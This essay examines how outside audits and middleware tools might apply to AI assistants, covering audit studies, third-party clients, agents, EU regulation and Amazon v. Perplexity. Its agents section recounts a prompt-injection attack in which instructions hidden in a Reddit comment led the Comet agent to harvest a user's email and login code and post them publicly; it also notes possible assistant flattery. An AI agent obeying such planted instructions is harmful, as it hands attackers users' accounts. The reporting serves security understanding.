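Assistants emphasize some points over others even when they recommend nothing. If a user asks whether to quit a job, an answer that opens with "yes" and mentions the risks in its fourth paragraph gives a different impression from one that gives the same content in the reverse order.

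### Where the likeness to a feed ends

A reranking extension works because the platform sends the browser a batch of separate posts, whereas an assistant sends finished text. If an assistant recommends three hotels, the browser doesn't receive the other 40 that its search may have turned up. Some assistants list the pages they consulted, but the list doesn't show how the model weighed them or what it took from its training.

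Outsiders have one advantage in studying assistants rather than feeds, which is that most of the web pages an assistant leaves out are public, while Facebook holds the posts it leaves out of a feed. A tool can run its own search to find, for example, a good hotel that the assistant left out.

An assistant's ranking is also harder to separate from the rest of its answer. X's code has a weight for replies, which an outsider can read and argue about, but a language model has no specific weight for "quiet hotels". The same calculation produces both the choice of hotel and the description of it. Reordering the sentences, as middleware reorders posts in a feed, would mostly make the answer worse.

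Answers also vary between runs. For *AIs Are Highly Inconsistent When Recommending Brands or Products* (2026), Rand Fishkin of the marketing company SparkToro had about 600 volunteers put 12 requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, nearly 3,000 times in all. Two answers from ChatGPT or Google to the same request had less than a 1 in 100 chance of containing the same list of brands. Some brands still appeared much more often than others, so an auditor can measure how often an assistant recommends something, but needs many answers to do it:

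margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of answers)

If a hotel appears in 40% of an assistant's answers, a sample of 10 answers gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, 100 answers give about 10, and 1,000 give about 3. To reliably detect that an assistant recommends the hotel to 40% of women and 50% of men, a researcher would need nearly 400 answers for each group. A screenshot of one odd answer shows that the assistant can give that answer, but not how often it does.

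Chats are also more private than posts. People write most posts for some kind of audience, but they ask assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often name other people. They have good reason to refuse to share these conversations, especially after several popular extensions stole users' chats, and those who do share are likely to have less to hide.

### Studying assistants from outside

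The easiest way to protect users' chats is to study assistants without collecting them. Anyone can put questions to an assistant and record the answers, but they can't see a stranger's feed this way.

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight chatbots could identify news articles. They gave each chatbot excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

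The test has clear right answers, so it is easy to check and repeat. But few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the models from early 2025 are now far out of date.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more ordinary questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 31% of all answers had serious problems with sources. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, at 76%. The journalists were well qualified to spot errors about their own reporting, but their employers compete with assistants for an audience, so it would be valuable for people without that interest to repeat the audit.

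Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, but they saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measures how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

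The scripted questions in an audit may differ from the ones people really ask. Many audits also use a company's API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but a model reached that way lacks the instructions, memory and search settings that the company adds in its own app. Even a careful audit can therefore test a product that hardly anyone uses. Automating the app itself avoids this problem but may break the company's terms of service.

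Software that records browsing captures how people actually use AI-written answers. *Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on Links When an AI Summary Appears in the Results* (2025), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to have it recorded in March 2025. When Google put an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Still, if so few people open the sources, the choice of what goes into the answer matters more than the list of links.

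Exported histories can reveal what an assistant has stored about its users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Das and colleagues studied 2,050 ChatGPT "memories" from 80 users. ChatGPT keeps these notes about a person for later conversations, and it had created 96% of them without the user asking. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights, such as the person's preferences or state of mind. Scripted accounts normally start without memories, so they would miss any effect these notes have on recommendations. The donated notes alone don't measure that effect either.

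The Washington Post's *We Analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) used another source, chats that users had shared through public links and the Internet Archive had saved. ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" or "correct" nearly ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". This may be flattery, but people also ask about many things that are true. The method also has an ethical problem, because someone who sends a friend a link probably doesn't expect a newspaper to read the chat.

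A better design would combine donations with scripts. Researchers could ask volunteers for questions instead of whole conversations, remove the names, and put each question to the assistant 100 times from new accounts. They could then repeat the test with accounts with different memories. This would keep the questions realistic, produce enough responses to measure, and show whether memory changes the answers. Northeastern's National Internet Observatory would be a good place to try it.

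### Four ways to change the answer

Outsiders who want to change what an assistant tells people can intervene in the browser, build their own app, offer a choice of models, or supply an agent that acts on websites for the user.

| Tool | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Extension that rewrites answers | The text on the screen | Everything that produced the original answer |
| Third-party client | Instructions, memory, search and display | The model's training |
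| Choice among models | Whose model answers | Each model's training |
| Personal agent | What the user has to read and do on other sites | The agent's own model, and what each site offers it |

An extension can intercept an assistant's answer much as Piccardi's extension intercepted posts. It could remove an advertisement, warn that a link doesn't support a claim, or send the text to a second model with instructions to put the risks first. Rewriting would make the user wait, because assistants display answers as they write them and the second model needs most of the text before it can start. The second model can also add mistakes. The extension changes only the copy on the screen, so the assistant continues the conversation from its original answer and may refer to something the user never saw.

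A third-party client, a separate app that sends the user's questions to a model through the company's API, avoids this mismatch because it controls the whole conversation. Its developer can write the standing instructions, choose the search engine, keep the memories on the user's own device and leave out advertising. The client also works on phones. The neutrality test by Westwood and colleagues suggests that instructions alone can noticeably change the answers.

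A client's developer could also run experiments by randomly giving consenting users different instructions and comparing the effects over several months, as Greenwood and Garg proposed doing with Bluesky feeds. But the client depends on an API that its owner can reprice or withdraw, as Twitter did, and the developer pays for every answer.

Choosing among models is the closest equivalent to Fukuyama's market in ranking services, and it exists without any law requiring it. Leaving ChatGPT is easier than leaving Facebook, because users mainly lose old conversations and memories rather than connections to friends. However, a choice among 24 models does little for someone who wants a conservative one if nearly all of them seem to lean left. Developers can go further by retraining models whose weights are public, which is the only one of these tools that changes the model itself.

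### Agents as middleware

A personal agent stands between the user and other companies' websites, so it is middleware for the whole web. The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, is a well-documented example. When a user tells it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

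Such an agent could ignore Amazon's sponsored products and sort the rest by the user's own criteria. It could also scroll through someone's feed and report only friends' posts. Unlike a reranking extension, it can search for more items when the first page is poor, but the site still chooses which results each search returns.

The site's order can influence the agent too. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site, randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and let AI agents choose among them. All the models favoured products in the top row, but the favoured column varied by model. The models were less likely to pick products with a "sponsored" label. An agent may therefore steer its user away from labelled ads and still pass on much of Amazon's ranking.

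The company that makes the agent also gains power. If millions of people let one agent do their shopping, the company could favour sellers who pay, and users would have even less to inspect than they do on Amazon, where they can at least scroll down to see other products.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which hardly affects rerankers. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and can mistake one for the other. Someone can therefore hide instructions in a page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them.

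Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet then:

1. opened the user's Perplexity account page and found the email address;
2. requested a one-time login code for the account;
3. opened the user's Gmail, where the code had arrived;
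4. posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but that protection didn't help here because Comet was acting with the user's access to all the sites. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave reported the problem.

Hidden instructions could also fool a reranker that uses a language model, but if the reranker can only sort posts, the worst result is a badly sorted feed. Agents can reduce the danger by asking before they send a message or buy something, or by working without access to the user's accounts, but each precaution makes them less useful. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

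### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, an AI assistant, as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, one of the EU's main laws for overseeing feeds. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. It will also have to publish an archive of its advertisements, so outsiders will be able to check it for missing ads, as the Ad Observatory did with Facebook's archive.

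The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, because the chat function often answers without searching. They compare the decision to Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its messages. Whether the duties apply to ordinary chat is still an open question.

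The distinction may mean little to users. If a teenager asks ChatGPT how to lose weight quickly and it searches the web first, the answer comes from the designated service. The same advice might fall outside the designation if ChatGPT answers from its training.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way around this, because the act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function might count as one. Their argument is good, since OpenAI could hardly assess how ChatGPT selects and summarizes sources without examining the model that does it. But the Commission has not adopted this reading, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer a narrower one.

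The act names media pluralism as a risk, so OpenAI's assessment should cover which publishers ChatGPT cites. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to internal data to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But Katrin Weller said twelve days later that regulators had not approved any such applications, so AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

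The most useful internal records would be the pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite, and the results of OpenAI's tests of different versions. Researchers could learn a lot from these without reading anyone's conversations. Requesting the conversations would be much harder to justify, since they are more sensitive than a year of viewing records and more difficult to anonymize.

The right to public data is harder to apply to AI assistants than to social media feeds. X has millions of public posts to collect, but a ChatGPT answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the right covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If that includes the answers to a researcher's own questions, the right might stop OpenAI from using its terms to forbid scripted audits, much as the Commission objected to X's ban on scraping. No regulator or court has yet decided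 this.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

For agents, access depends more on the law governing the websites they visit. In March 2026, Amazon persuaded a federal court in California to bar Perplexity from operating its Comet assistant inside Amazon customers' accounts while the companies' lawsuit continued. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August.

Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart. Both apply to a person who accesses a computer without permission, so the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. The user's browser sent the requests to Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user was entering the site and that the assistant was a tool. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken either law.

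The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

This distinguishes the case from *Power Ventures*, in which an outside company itself connected to Facebook. The difference depends on how the agent works. Some companies run agents in browsers on their own servers, and Amazon could argue that those companies, like Power, enter the site themselves.

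Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

So a developer probably doesn't violate anti-hacking law in the states the Ninth Circuit covers when a user's agent enters a site that forbids it. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left other claims open. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It could close a customer's account for using Comet, try to block the agent, or sue for breach of contract. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves.

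The ruling should also help people who study and change feeds, because the Ninth Circuit accepted much the same argument for Comet that Zuckerman had made for Unfollow Everything 2.0. Mozilla and EFF joined a brief that explained Comet's design to the court. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers. A research extension that sends a volunteer's feed to a university looks very similar. However, the ruling would not have prevented Facebook from disabling Barclay's account under its terms, as it did.

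### Opening phones and WhatsApp

An American court has limited one way of blocking AI agents. The EU has gone further and ordered companies to give rival assistants access. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that regulation is necessary because most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls how an assistant can reach them.

About 60% of mobile users in the EU use Google's Android. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use Android features that other assistants can't. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google under the Digital Markets Act to open 11 of these features free of charge. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists them, including starting an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen and carrying out tasks in other apps. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes, and until August 2028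 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

"Screen automation" could matter most for feeds. With the user's consent, it lets an assistant open an app in a hidden window and operate it as a person would. The assistant might open Instagram, read the first 100 posts and show the user a reordered selection. Nobody has shown that this would work well, and Instagram's terms might forbid it, but it is the first legal measure that could give outsiders access to phone feeds.

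Google may restrict five of the features, including screen automation, to apps that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent third parties will certify those apps, and each decision should take no more than four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that certification gives Google back some of the discretion that an earlier draft had removed. The objection is fair, since Google will be judging its own competitors. But a feature that can operate every app on a phone needs some vetting, as the extensions that stole conversations showed. Giving independent certifiers the final say would be better than leaving the decision to Google or having no vetting at all.

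A second decision on the same day requires Google to start selling anonymized search data to eligible rivals in January 2027, and chatbots with a search function can qualify, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Assistants depend on search results, and this data could help smaller companies rank web sources themselves instead of relying on Google's order.

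The dispute over WhatsApp is about reaching users. Meta had let other companies' assistants chat with people on WhatsApp through its business interface. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, lists their arrivals, from Luzia in April 2023 to ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. Meta then banned them, leaving only its own assistant, and later offered to readmit them for a fee.

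On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta said it would appeal (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. Schrepel finds no precedent for requiring free access in this kind of Commission order, and notes that the Commission did not say what fee would be lawful.

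The order lets a WhatsApp user send questions to ChatGPT. It doesn't let ChatGPT read or sort the user's other chats, so it gives users more assistants to choose from without making any of them middleware for WhatsApp.

### How much carries over

The best argument that these methods carry over is that AI assistants are already more open to outside scrutiny than feeds are. Anyone can question an assistant, so auditors don't need a platform's permission or a volunteer's private data. The companies sell access to their models, which Facebook has never done with its ranking system. The sources an assistant leaves out are mostly on the public web, and users can switch assistants without losing their connections to friends. Much of what the Stanford group wanted a law to create for Facebook therefore already exists for assistants, and courts and regulators have begun to protect some of it.

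The strongest argument against these methods carrying over to assistants is that outsiders can reach only the surface. A feed consists of other people's posts, so reordering it changes most of what the platform decided. Many of the important decisions about an assistant are made in the model's training, which extensions, clients and menus of models don't change. The tools that judge or rewrite answers also usually run on models from the same few companies. An agent needs access to a person's email and accounts to be much use, so choosing the wrong one could do far more harm than a bad feed.

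The argument that these methods carry over is convincing for studying AI assistants but weaker for changing them. Scripted audits have already found faults in assistants' sources and recommendations, cheaply and without exposing users, although the findings go out of date quickly. But none of the studies described here altered the answers people received in daily life and measured the effect, as Piccardi's and Stray's teams did with feeds. Researchers could run that experiment now with a third-party client. Until somebody does, claims that a better-designed assistant would make people wiser or less hostile rest on very small effects measured in feeds.
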